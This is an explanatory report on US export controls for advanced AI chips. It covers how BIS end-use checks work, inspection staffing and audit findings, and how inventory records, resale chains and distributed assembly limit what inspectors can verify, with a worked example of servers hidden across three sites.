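# What physical inspection and counting can verify in AI chip export controls

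## AI chip export controls and how an end-use check works

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the servers built around them, mainly to keep them from China's armed forces and from Chinese companies that could train advanced AI models on them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules, decides on license applications and investigates violations. It also posts export control officers abroad, who visit foreign buyers to check whether exported goods are where they should be.

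Such a visit is an end-use check. A pre-license check takes place before shipment, and the officer mostly looks at the buyer. A post-shipment verification takes place after delivery, when the officer can also look at the goods. Both are meant to catch diversion, which means moving controlled goods to a place, user or use that the rules or the license do not allow.

### What the United States controls, and for whom

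The controls date from October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has revised them several times since. Its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists the relevant codes. Codes 3A090.a and 4A090.a cover the chips and the computers that contain them. Codes ending in ".z" cover other equipment with such chips inside, such as servers under 5A992.z, so a buyer cannot avoid the controls by ordering the chips already installed.

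Whether the controls cover a chip depends mostly on its total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200, a data-center chip from 2024, performs nearly 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The strictest category starts at 4,800, or lower for chips with high performance relative to their area.

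The export rules are strictest for Macau and Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. That group includes more than 20 countries, among them China, Iran and North Korea, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The rules depend on the company as well as the destination, so a firm whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China needs a license even for a data center in another country.

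Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to send advanced AI chips to China under a presumption of denial. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 meets both limits, but the newer B200 does not. Applicants must certify, among other things, that their shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of their shipments to customers in the United States, and that the recipient will screen remote users. An independent American laboratory must also test each shipment, or a representative sample of it, before export. This test confirms the chips' capabilities but doesn't verify where they go afterwards.

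The US has approved far more AI chips for sale to China than companies have shipped. BIS approved the sale of nearly 900,000 in six months (Deccan Chronicle, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months*, 2026), but the congressional records behind that figure carry the note "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China also requires import licenses. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, and most of each company's US-licensed allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By mid-November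 Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

Licensed sales make an inspector's job harder in one respect. Finding an H200 in a Chinese data center used to be strong evidence of a violation. Now the chip may be there lawfully, and an inspector can tell only by matching it to a particular license and shipment.

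The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Commerce released it on 16 November 2026 and cited a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in those five countries. (The rule uses "Super Intelligence" where older rules use "artificial intelligence", after an executive order changed the term.) Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS never enforced. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) connects the timing with President Trump's departure for China that day and with earlier reporting that Commerce had ignored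 smuggling.

The rule took effect on 19 November, and it changes how an officer in, say, Malaysia can check a sale. When a sale needs no license, there is no application, so BIS has no reason to do a pre-license check and no license conditions to enforce against the buyer. BIS could already find a shipment that needed no license in the export records and visit the buyer afterwards, but a license application gives it a named end user and a stated quantity before anything ships.

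### From chip to rack

An AI chip of this class is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of processor first made for video games that also suits the arithmetic of AI. In a data center, the chips are always inside several layers of equipment, each of which can be identified separately.

| Unit | What it is | GPUs it holds | Serial number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | The processor, sealed in a package with its memory | 1 | An electronic identifier inside the chip |
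| GPU module | The packaged chip on a small circuit board, under a heat sink | 1 | Chip maker's label on the module; software can also read the number |
| Baseboard | The large board that connects the modules | Usually 8 | Its own label, inside the server |
| Server | A metal case with the baseboard, ordinary processors, network cards and power supplies | Usually 8 | Server maker's label on the outside of the case |
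| Rack | A cabinet of servers | Often 32 to 64; 72 in some newer designs | Sometimes a label from the firm that assembled it |

The standard server has held eight GPUs for several years. Each server draws around 10 kilowatts, so many data centers put only four in a rack. At that density, a purchase of 4,096 GPUs fills 512 servers in 128 racks.

In Nvidia's newer NVL72 design, by contrast, the whole rack works as one machine. It holds 72 GPUs in 18 thin trays of four, and each GPU consists of two pieces of silicon in one package. The same rack can therefore be counted as one system, 18 servers, 72 GPUs or 144 chips. If the paperwork uses a different unit from the one an inspector counts, the inspector has to know which design is in the room to convert between them.

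Serial numbers raise a similar problem. The server's manufacturer applies the label that an officer can read from the aisle, and that label identifies the server rather than the eight controlled modules inside it. To read the modules' serial numbers, someone has to slide out the tray that holds them or log in to the running server and have its software list them. The officer needs the operator's help for either method. Without that step, a matching label shows that the right case is present, but the officer can only infer what is inside.

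### The five steps of an end-use check

The fullest public description of the procedure is in the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026). The audit covers checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 related to Russia and Belarus. It is not about AI chips, but it describes the general process BIS uses for controlled exports.

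**Targeting.** An export compliance specialist searches shipping records, license records and intelligence reports for exports that look risky, and proposes which ones to check. Both licensed and unlicensed exports are eligible. BIS's 2025 guidance to industry lists warning signs for AI chips, including a large order to a residential address, a buyer with almost no online presence, and a data center that cannot affirm it has the power, cooling or floor space to run what it ordered. The guidance also singles out data centers of 10 megawatts or more for extra scrutiny. At 10 kilowatts per server, and allowing for cooling, 10 megawatts can power somewhat fewer than a thousand eight-GPU servers.

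BIS has written targeting priorities, but most of the specialists the auditors interviewed did not know about them or did not use them. One specialist searched for transactions 12 months old, while another went as far back as five years. None had done a risk assessment for their region, and they searched millions of shipping records by hand and with spreadsheets. So if BIS has never visited a site, that is weak evidence that anyone judged the site safe.

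Before an end-use check, the specialist notifies the foreign government, the company, or both. The inspecting team then arranges a date with the US embassy and the host government. These steps are often unavoidable because American officials have no right to enter a building in another country. But a dishonest company that receives notice has time to prepare.

**Inspection.** An export control officer visits the place where the shipment was supposed to end up. Sometimes a special agent goes instead, or a "sentinel team" of agents on a temporary trip from the United States. The visitors check whether the license terms are being followed, try to confirm that the items are accounted for and in use as declared, collect evidence, and write a trip report with a recommended rating.

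Within five days of the check, the specialist enters the results, the recommended rating and any follow-up in the BIS case system. A supervisor reviews the entry and decides the final rating. The supervisor has usually not seen the goods and depends on the file, but the auditors found that evidence from inspections was not reaching supervisors for review.

**Reporting.** What follows depends on the rating:

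- *Favorable* means that the end user is using the item in full compliance with the license terms and US export rules. BIS takes no further action.
- *Unfavorable* means that there are signs of a violation, such as unauthorized use or diversion to another user or location. The specialist puts the parties on an internal watch list and opens an investigative lead.
- *Unverified* means that the officer could not complete the check. Perhaps the company refused to cooperate or limited access, or the officer could not find the business, or could not establish what had become of the goods. The parties go on the watch list, and the specialist nominates them for the Unverified List. That list is public, and exporters who deal with a company on it lose the use of license exceptions.

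Specialists also did not always open the lead after an unfavorable check or complete the follow-up after an unverified one.

Of the 676 checks in the audit, 544 ended as favorable, 38 as unfavorable and 94 as unverified. Specialists pick targets that look suspicious, and each picks differently, so the unfavorable share of about 6% is not a reliable diversion rate. Unfavorable results rose from 2 of 174 checks in the first year to 36 of 502 in the second, but the figures cannot show whether this reflects more diversion or better targeting. The unverified group deserves more attention than it tends to get, because it was more than twice the size of the unfavorable one, and goods that an officer cannot find may have been successfully diverted.

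### Four questions in one rating

A favorable rating covers whether the goods are there, what they are, who is in charge of them and what they are used for, and an officer needs different evidence for each. Suppose a company in Malaysia has declared 100 servers with 800 H200 chips at a data center there.

*Are the items here?* This is the question that counting addresses. The officer walks along the racks and counts the servers, or counts some and infers the rest.

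An officer who finds a hundred servers in a room still has to establish that they are the hundred exported from the United States under the license. The operator may have bought other servers of the same model elsewhere and can show those instead. Someone may also have removed the GPUs from the cases or filled the racks with lookalike equipment. To identify the exported items, the officer needs serial numbers from the export records, for individual modules if possible, and some reason to believe that the numbers on the equipment are genuine.

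An inspector walking through a data center can see very little evidence of who controls the chips. Data centers commonly rent out floor space, so the owner of the building, the owner of the servers and the customer who runs programs on them can be three companies in three countries. The evidence of who controls the chips is in ownership records, leases and the list of people who hold administrator passwords.

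*What are they used for?* Customers reach these machines over the internet, so a company in Shenzhen can train a model in Malaysia without moving any hardware. BIS closed part of this gap with the second half of the November rule. Exporters now need a license when they know that the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12,000,000, at one data center or across several linked ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centers that already provided this service have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue.

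The threshold comes to about 760 H200 chips, or 95 servers. The Malaysian company can rent 90 of its servers to a Chinese customer and stay below the threshold. If it rents out all 100, it needs a license unless the customer uses them for a commercial recommender system. The rule exempts these systems, which pick products or videos for users of a shop or social network. The officer would count 100 servers in each case.

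## How many checks a small inspection staff can make

The officer responsible for checking the Malaysian data center is also responsible for every other buyer of controlled American goods in the region. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* counts one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and about 1,500 end-use checks a year worldwide. Those checks cover everything BIS controls, including chips, aircraft parts and machine tools.

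### Officers and their regions

At the start of 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had 11 export control officers abroad. Kurland's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Improving Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), lists two each in Beijing and Frankfurt and one each in Dubai, Helsinki, Hong Kong, Istanbul, New Delhi, Singapore and Taipei. BIS also had an analyst in Canada. The bureau's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) gives the number of officers as 12, but its list of cities includes Ottawa, so it probably counts the analyst.

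The latest official number is higher, at 25. In July 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026) requested enough money from Congress to raise the number of enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65. Kessler did not say where the 25 were or whether BIS had filled all 25 posts. BIS probably hadn't, because in February *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026) described the hiring from a recent funding increase as still to come. That left five months to recruit about 13 people and send them abroad. The number of officers at work is therefore probably between 12 and 25.

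Each officer covers the countries around their post. BIS can reach the many countries outside these areas only with sentinel teams, pairs of agents who fly in from the United States. According to *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, BIS could check companies in such a country only every two to three years. South America had no officer in September 2024, when the head of export enforcement mentioned flying agents to Brazil (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Wish List Includes More Agents Overseas, Better Analytical Tools, Official Says*).

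The rule of November 2026 singled out Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand for their high risk of diversion. All but Brazil are in the area that Grunewald assigns to one officer. BIS may have put some of its new posts in these countries, but the published numbers don't show it.

### The budget and the new posts

BIS's budget has grown quickly since 2024, and the agency has asked for much more. The US fiscal year runs from October to September, so fiscal 2027 began in October 2026.

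| Fiscal year | BIS budget | Enforcement budget | Enforcement positions | Posts abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $191 million | $86 million | 247 | 12, with the analyst |
| 2026 | $235 million | $122 million | 299 | 25 |
| 2027 (requested) | $450 million | $301 million | 669 | 65 |

The totals for 2026 and 2027 come from Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*, and the enforcement figures for those years come from Kessler.

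The growth follows years in which the workload rose faster than the budget. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the budget for core export control work had barely changed since 2010 after adjusting for inflation, while license applications doubled from about 20,000 in 2012 to more than 40,000 in 2023.

The 2027 request would add 290 enforcement agents in the United States and 40 export control officers abroad (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee that new agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026)). This argument favors domestic agents, who build cases against exporters that can pay fines. Officers abroad bring in much less, because most of their visits find no violation.

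It is also unclear how BIS arrived at 65. In June 2025 it wanted to go from 12 officers to 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), and a year later it wanted more than twice that. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found in 2025 that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and determined its staffing needs one budget at a time. Some in Congress want to set a minimum by law. Kamlager-Dove's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (2026) proposed at least 30 officers abroad for five years.

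### How many visits an officer can make

BIS recorded 2,988 end-use checks across fiscal years 2022 and 2023, and more than 1,440 in fiscal 2024. Agents sent from the United States made about a fifth of the checks that targeted diversion to Russia. If these agents made the same share of all checks, the 11 officers made the rest, about 1,150 a year, or roughly two a week each. The officers also have to work with host governments, advise embassies and explain the rules to companies.

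At that pace, the officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia can make about a hundred visits a year, for all goods and all countries in the region.

Sentinel teams work much faster, usually completing 25 to 30 checks in a week. If the two agents work together for 40 hours a week, they have about an hour and a half for each check, including travel between sites. That is enough to confirm that a company exists and to look at a machine on its factory floor. A data center with 512 servers in 128 racks would take far longer, especially if the agents read the serial numbers of the GPU modules inside the servers.

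Language is another constraint. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations cites a former BIS official who recalled that the bureau had one employee proficient in Mandarin.

When priorities change, BIS has to reassign the same few people. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, BIS turned much of its checking toward companies that might be passing goods to Russia. The Senate staff counted 1,304 such checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023, or 44% of the total. The inspector general's auditors found only 676 that BIS had recorded as mainly about Russia or Belarus, so the share depends on how checks are classified. BIS still made only five checks in Armenia in those two fiscal years and none in neighboring Georgia, although exports from four American chip makers to Armenia were nearly 12 times higher in 2023 than in 2021.

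### When the host government delays or refuses

An officer with time for a visit still needs the host government's consent, which China withheld for more than two years before October 2022. Kurland describes how BIS then gave foreign governments 60 days to make a requested check possible. If a government doesn't, BIS may put the company on the Unverified List. If another 60 days pass without a completed check, BIS may put the company on the Entity List, which means exporters need a license to sell it controlled goods.

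The policy punishes a company when its government delays a check, so the company has a reason to press its own officials. In 2023 BIS put 31 parties in China on the Unverified List because it could not schedule their checks in time. In the year after announcing the policy, BIS completed more than 130 checks in China, after more than two years without any. Kurland credits the policy, and the timing supports this. The policy did not work in Russia, and BIS eventually moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List.

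Even with a deadline, a company with something to hide can have two months before it risks the first penalty, and four before it risks the second, to bring servers back or borrow some. The threat of a listing also does little to deter owners who are ready to abandon a shell company.

The November 2026 rule also gives governments in Southeast Asia a reason to let officers in. The Bureau of Industry and Security will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, and may respond with import restrictions or further license requirements.

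### Checks in China that nobody finished

Some checks failed for reasons that had nothing to do with consent. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), published in June, covers post-shipment verifications of goods sent to China and Hong Kong. The auditors took all 642 verifications that BIS approved from October 2019 to September 2024. They looked up each one in the BIS case system to see whether staff had completed it on time and followed up on the result. They also compared the number of verifications with the number of exports:

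| Fiscal year | Verifications approved | Exports to China and Hong Kong (millions) | Exports per verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | 1.57 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 84 | 2.07 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 62 | 2.02 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 238 | 1.91 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 174 | 1.79 | 10,300 |
| All five years | 642 | 9.35 | 14,600 |

Over the five years, BIS approved verifications for about 0.007% of these exports. The jump in fiscal 2023 fits the new policy on delayed checks, which BIS announced in the first week of that fiscal year.

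The table counts approvals, not visits. BIS approved 146 verifications in fiscal 2021 and 2022, when mainland China was allowing almost none. Most of those checks must have been made in Hong Kong, made later, or not made at all.

Of the 642 verifications, 99 were still open in the case system, including 23 that nobody had carried out. The goods in those 23 cases were worth about $1.75 million, but the public version of the audit redacts what they were. The auditors write that "most" of the other 76 had taken place, so the number of missed visits may be slightly higher than 23.

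In the 76 cases, the main problem was paperwork. Under BIS guidance, a specialist has 10 days to send a supervisor a favorable result and 5 days to send an unfavorable or unverified one. Half of the cases had been open for more than a year, and eight for at least two years. In 13 cases the specialist had not put the Chinese party on the BIS watch list after a bad result, and in five cases had not opened an investigative lead.

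A supervisor partly blamed the case system, which can't send reminders. Someone has to open the records one at a time to find an overdue verification. BIS managers learned about the backlog from the auditors.

BIS disputed the auditors' conclusion that it had not taken adequate action on China, arguing that checks are only one part of its enforcement. But it accepted both recommendations. Supervisors are to track each verification from approval to closure and report regularly to the head of export enforcement.

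### How BIS loses the value of a visit

The inspector general's May 2026 audit of checks related to Russia and Belarus shows in more detail what happens before and after a visit. The auditors examined 157 files: all 132 checks with an unfavorable or unverified result, and 25 favorable ones that they selected by judgment. Because the sample was not random, its error rates may not hold for BIS checks in general. But it includes every unfavorable or unverified check in the group, and follow-up matters most in those cases.

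Some checks are wasted at the first step, choosing which shipments to inspect. A senior official compared searching millions of shipping records by hand to "finding a needle in a haystack". The case system was originally meant for tracking investigations, and it can't combine data from several sources or suggest shipments to check. Some new specialists didn't have the clearance to search certain export databases, so they worked from spreadsheets that colleagues gave them. If a specialist misses the risky shipment, the officer makes an equally expensive trip to check a safer one.

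BIS also has trouble learning from its past choices of targets, because specialists kept no record of why they made them. The inspector general reported inconsistent targeting in 2020, and BIS agreed to write procedures. The guides it produced explained how to enter data but not how to find a risky shipment.

To prepare for a visit, specialists ask the exporter for the license, the invoice and the shipping records, but BIS doesn't require specialists to obtain them. An officer who arrives without these documents can count the servers in a room but has little to compare the count with.

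The evidence from a visit can also go missing. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that the case system lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence for 111 of the 157 checks. When the auditors asked, specialists could supply more documents for 79 of these. For seven checks they found nothing, not even the officer's trip report. If an officer photographs the labels on a hundred servers, BIS can use the photographs to check a year later whether the same servers are there, or to show a prosecutor what the company presented. If BIS loses the photographs, a second visit can't replace them, because the officer can only record what is there on the later date.

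Even with a complete file, a bad result has little effect until someone acts on it. An unverified check should put the company on the watch list within days. The auditors found this for the 94 unverified checks:

| When the company went on the watch list | Checks |
|---|---|
| On time | 26 |
| After 60 to 180 days | 20 |
| After 180 to 365 days | 10 |
| After more than a year | 23 |
| Never | 15 |

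BIS took as long as 706 days to add a company to its watch list, and it added 19 companies only after the auditors asked about them. The list flags a company's license applications for closer review. If a company applies for another license before it is listed, the reviewer may not know that an officer failed to find its last shipment.

The watch list doesn't help with sales that need no license, because there is no application to flag. The public Unverified List is more useful for those sales, since exporters can look up a customer on it. Only 8 of the 94 unverified checks led to a listing. In one of the other cases, a company had ignored the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the buyer was supposed to be. The officer recommended the company for the Unverified List, but the specialist never nominated it.

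Seven of the 38 unfavorable checks also had no investigative lead. When a specialist does open a lead, it goes to agents who already have too much to do. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported that its field agents averaged 23 cases each, compared with 6 to 10 for agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. More officers abroad would produce more leads, so BIS would also need more agents at home to pursue them.

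### What "less than 1 percent" means

Both audits correctly state that BIS checks less than 1% of exports each year. For China and Hong Kong, the share is below 0.01%. In the May audit, the inspector general concluded that such a low share gives no assurance that the checks reduce the threat. But the share is a poor measure of how well BIS covers the exports that matter.

The first problem with measuring checks as a share of all American exports is that, as BIS told the auditors, most of those exports are outside its jurisdiction and many others, such as farm products, pose no national security risk. License applications are a narrower basis for comparison. BIS processed more than 45,000 of them in 2024 and made more than 1,440 checks in fiscal 2024. That is about three checks for every hundred applications, compared with a few for every hundred thousand exports. The license figure is also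 rough, because BIS checks some exports that needed no license, and one license can cover several shipments.

The second problem is that BIS doesn't choose its checks at random. If 20 of 1,000 shipments are diverted and an agency checks 50 at random, it will visit one diverted shipment on average. If its analysts can make a diverted shipment ten times as likely to be picked as a legitimate one, it will visit eight or nine. The agency checks 5% of shipments in both cases, but the number of diverted shipments it visits depends on its targeting. The auditors' findings on BIS's targeting are more worrying than the percentage of shipments it checks.

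AI servers are easier to inspect than most exports because they are expensive and large numbers of them sit in the same building. Grunewald's cost estimates imply a price of about $50,000 per chip, so a purchase of 4,096 chips would be worth about $200 million, and one visit could cover all of it. An agency that went to the largest sites first could reach a large share of the chips with relatively few visits, although it would miss smugglers who place many small orders. Grunewald estimates that reliable detection would still take about 70 inspections a month, or 840 a year, for every million chips. Because this would be a large task for BIS, Grunewald proposes using private auditors.

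BIS also argued in its defense that its resources limit how many checks it can make. In the period of the May audit, it had 11 officers, one analyst and the sentinel program. It added that almost 20% of the Russia and Belarus checks had a result other than favorable, which it said showed that the checks were effective.

The argument about resources is fair, but the argument about results is weaker. Most of that 20% were unverified checks, which don't show whether there was a violation. BIS would also need to choose some checks at random to tell whether its specialists chose their targets well or diversion is common everywhere.

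The auditors asked BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused, saying that an arbitrary number would push staff to rush their visits. The inspector general replied that BIS already sets targets for end-use checks in its annual performance plan. BIS's concern about rushing is reasonable, given how little time its sentinel teams have for each check. But BIS could estimate how many checks are needed without setting a quota for each officer. Without that estimate, it is hard to judge whether 25 officers are too few or 65 are enough.

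Neither the two audits nor BIS's budget request and testimony give a separate count of checks on AI chips. Grunewald estimates that BIS "likely" makes very few routine checks on them. The public record therefore can't show how many AI data centers, if any, the officer for Southeast Asia visited last year.

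## Inventory records and assembly in several places

An officer who counts 100 servers at the Malaysian data center can't tell whether any are missing without knowing how many the company should have there. If it should have 130, someone has moved the other 30.

Inspectors compare their count with the declared inventory, the list of chips or servers that a site is supposed to hold. Avellar and Grunewald explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) that inspectors can confirm the right chips are present only if they have a record of which chips belong there. But the operator usually draws up the list, so a company that has diverted 30 servers can leave them off and the count will still match. To catch this, inspectors have to compare the list with records that the operator didn't write.

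### The balance an inspector needs

For one type of chip, one company and one date, the calculation is:

*expected stock = received − lawfully resold − returned or scrapped*

Suppose the Malaysian company has received 1,000 H200 chips over two years. It has resold 160 to a company in Thailand and returned 40 faulty ones to the manufacturer for a refund. It should have 800 left, in 100 servers of eight chips each, and the officer counts 100 servers.

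The numbers agree, but they depend on two claims about chips that are no longer there. If the Thai buyer doesn't exist, 160 chips may be in China even though the count in Malaysia is correct. The officer therefore needs evidence of what left as well as what arrived.

All the figures also have to be for the same day. The company has already received any servers waiting in a warehouse, but an officer walking through the data center won't see them.

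Without a declared inventory, an officer can still notice a very large gap. Avellar and Grunewald describe an inspector who has only a rough idea that a site should have a great many chips, and finds a building that couldn't hold them. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) does a similar check for OBON, a Bangkok company that reportedly received servers worth about $2.5 billion. Those servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. An inspector using a check this rough would not notice 30 servers missing out of 130.

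### Which records BIS can see

Several companies and governments hold the records behind the balance, and BIS routinely receives only some of them.

| Term | Who has records | What BIS can see without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Received | Sellers, carriers, the buyer and customs offices | License applications, and filings for exports from the United States |
| Lawfully resold | The company that resells and its customer | A license application, if the resale needed a license |
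| Returned or scrapped | The operator and the manufacturer | Usually nothing |

Exporters file shipment details electronically before the goods leave the United States, and BIS can search these filings. Together with license applications, they give quantities and end users. But these records add up everything a buyer has ordered or received over the years, without subtracting what the buyer no longer has.

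License applications can also overstate how many chips arrived, because a license only permits shipment. Companies have shipped far fewer chips to China than BIS has approved.

Export filings cover goods that leave from the United States, but many AI servers don't. If a company in Taiwan builds a server around Nvidia chips and ships it to Malaysia, American export rules still apply to the server, but nobody files an American export record. Before November 2026, many such sales also needed no license, so BIS may have had no record of them. The new license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries should produce an application for each new sale that isn't exempt, but not for chips already in those countries.

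BIS knows even less about the chips that leave a site. Avellar and Grunewald report that the ordinary recordkeeping rule, section 762.2(a) of the export regulations, doesn't require inventory logs. A company can keep every required contract and invoice and still have no list of what is in its building.

Authorities in the host country have some of the missing information. Malaysia requires no license to import AI chips, but it has required a permit to export American ones since July 2025, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). Smugglers won't apply for a permit, but inspectors can still check a company's account against the permit records. If the Malaysian company says it sold 160 chips to Thailand last spring and the authorities have no record of a permit for them, either the sale didn't happen or the export was illegal.

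### What validated data centers have to record

BIS already requires better records in one program. It vets some data center operators in advance as Data Center Validated End Users, and exporters can then ship to them without a separate license for each order. In return, the operators must keep inventory logs and send BIS a report every six months.

Two consecutive reports let BIS check the balance over a short period. If an operator reports 800 chips in June, then receives 80 and scraps four, its December report should list 876. An officer who visits in December can count the chips and compare the total with that number. If the log includes serial numbers, BIS can also see which chips left between the two reports and ask for proof of where each one went.

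The operator still writes the log, so BIS has to compare it with sellers' records. The program also covers only operators that apply, and a company that plans to divert chips has little reason to accept the extra reporting when it can buy them another way.

### From the chip designer to the final buyer

To check what a company received, an officer would like to start with Nvidia's sales records. But Nvidia doesn't sell most of its data center GPUs directly to the companies that use them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. A GPU can pass through several companies on the way:

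- Nvidia designs the chip and sells some products directly to end customers.
- Server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE buy GPUs and sell finished servers.
- A few large distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, buy in bulk and mostly supply resellers.
- Resellers, many of them small firms, sell to the end customer or to another reseller.

Each company knows its own supplier and its own customer. Nvidia may know that it sold 8,000 GPUs to a server builder, and the builder may know that it sold 1,000 servers to a distributor. The name of the data center where the servers end up may appear only in the files of a small reseller in Singapore.

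Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors trace a random sample of chips through this chain, from the manufacturer's contract to the intake record at the data center. They don't think auditors could trace every chip. Even for a sample, they expect the method to work mainly for direct sales by American companies and their foreign subsidiaries, because further down the chain auditors need access to foreign companies' books. Buyers can also forge documents, so Avellar and Grunewald expect the method to catch only smugglers of low or moderate skill.

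### Who is liable after a resale

The law gives sellers some reason to find out where their chips go. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for what a distributor or reseller does with the chips only if they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert them. That standard covers more than what a seller admits to knowing. A warning sign obliges a seller to ask questions, and the seller may not "self-blind", for example by telling its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the chips. In a letter to the Commerce Department that the Senate Banking Committee published, senators argued that Nvidia also can't hand this responsibility to its partners.

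Foreign resellers are liable too, because American export rules still apply to the goods after they leave the country. BIS can act alone to impose a civil penalty on a foreign company, but for a criminal case, the Justice Department has to indict someone and usually get another country to extradite them.

Guidance on resale could also fill in part of the balance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 guidance suggests that sellers ask whether a customer will use, stock or resell the goods, and get the next customer's name and address if the customer plans to resell. It also suggests that each customer promise to pass the same requirements on to its own buyers. If every seller did this, an officer could follow a chip from one company to the next. But these practices are only recommended, and the chain of records ends at the first reseller that lies or doesn't follow them.

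### How assembly divides the record

The hardware changes form as it moves through these companies. Under distributed assembly, companies buy, ship and put together the parts in several places, so no single site or record shows the whole quantity. An eight-GPU server might come together like this:

1. One factory makes the chip and another seals it in a package with its memory. The chip has its electronic identifier from this stage on.
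2. A third factory builds the package into a GPU module and applies the chip maker's label.
3. A board manufacturer fits eight modules to a baseboard and gives the baseboard a number of its own.
4. A server builder installs the baseboard in a case and puts its own serial number on the outside. The export code can change here too, because the exporter is now shipping a server instead of chips.
5. Another firm may install the servers in racks, or the customer may do it on site.

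These steps can take place in different countries. By the end, four or five companies may each have recorded the same GPU under a different number. The server builder's production record can link the number on the case to the eight modules inside, and the officer needs that record to check whether those modules are the original ones. The record goes out of date whenever someone replaces a module without telling the builder.

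The same GPUs can also appear in export records more than once. Suppose a company exports 80 baseboards holding 640 GPUs from the United States for assembly abroad, brings the finished servers back, and then exports them to Malaysia. Its export filings add up to 1,280 GPUs, although only 640 exist. If the company instead ships the servers to Malaysia straight from the foreign factory, the filings show 640 GPUs going to the country of assembly and none to Malaysia.

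A buyer can divide the record further by splitting an order among affiliates and resellers, each buying too little to attract attention. BIS tells exporters to look closely at data centers of 10 megawatts or more, so a buyer could also avoid that scrutiny by using four sites of four megawatts each.

Known smuggling cases often involve small shipments. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million. The average shipment was worth $268,000, which is less than the price of one eight-GPU server at $50,000 per chip.

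### Three correct counts and 30 missing servers

An invented example shows how a company can pass every inspection and still be missing hardware. A cloud company buys 240 eight-GPU servers for sites in three countries. Its Malaysian site receives 100 finished servers from the United States. Its Thai site receives 80 servers that a builder in Taiwan made and sold through a distributor. Its Indonesian site receives 60 baseboards, also from Taiwan, and is supposed to install them in cases it buys locally.

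An officer visits each site and asks for its inventory and an explanation of anything that has left:

| Site | Received | "Sent to another site" | Declared inventory | Officer's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 100 | 10, to Thailand | 90 | 90 |
| Thailand | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Indonesia | 60 | 20, to Malaysia | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 240 | 30 | 210 | 210 |

Each site's count matches its inventory, and its inventory matches its records of what it received and sent. But a transfer within the company should appear in both the sender's and the receiver's records. The Malaysian site recorded sending 10 servers to Thailand, and the Indonesian site recorded sending 20 baseboards to Malaysia for assembly, but neither receiving site recorded getting them. The company is short by 30 servers, or 240 GPUs, an eighth of everything it bought.

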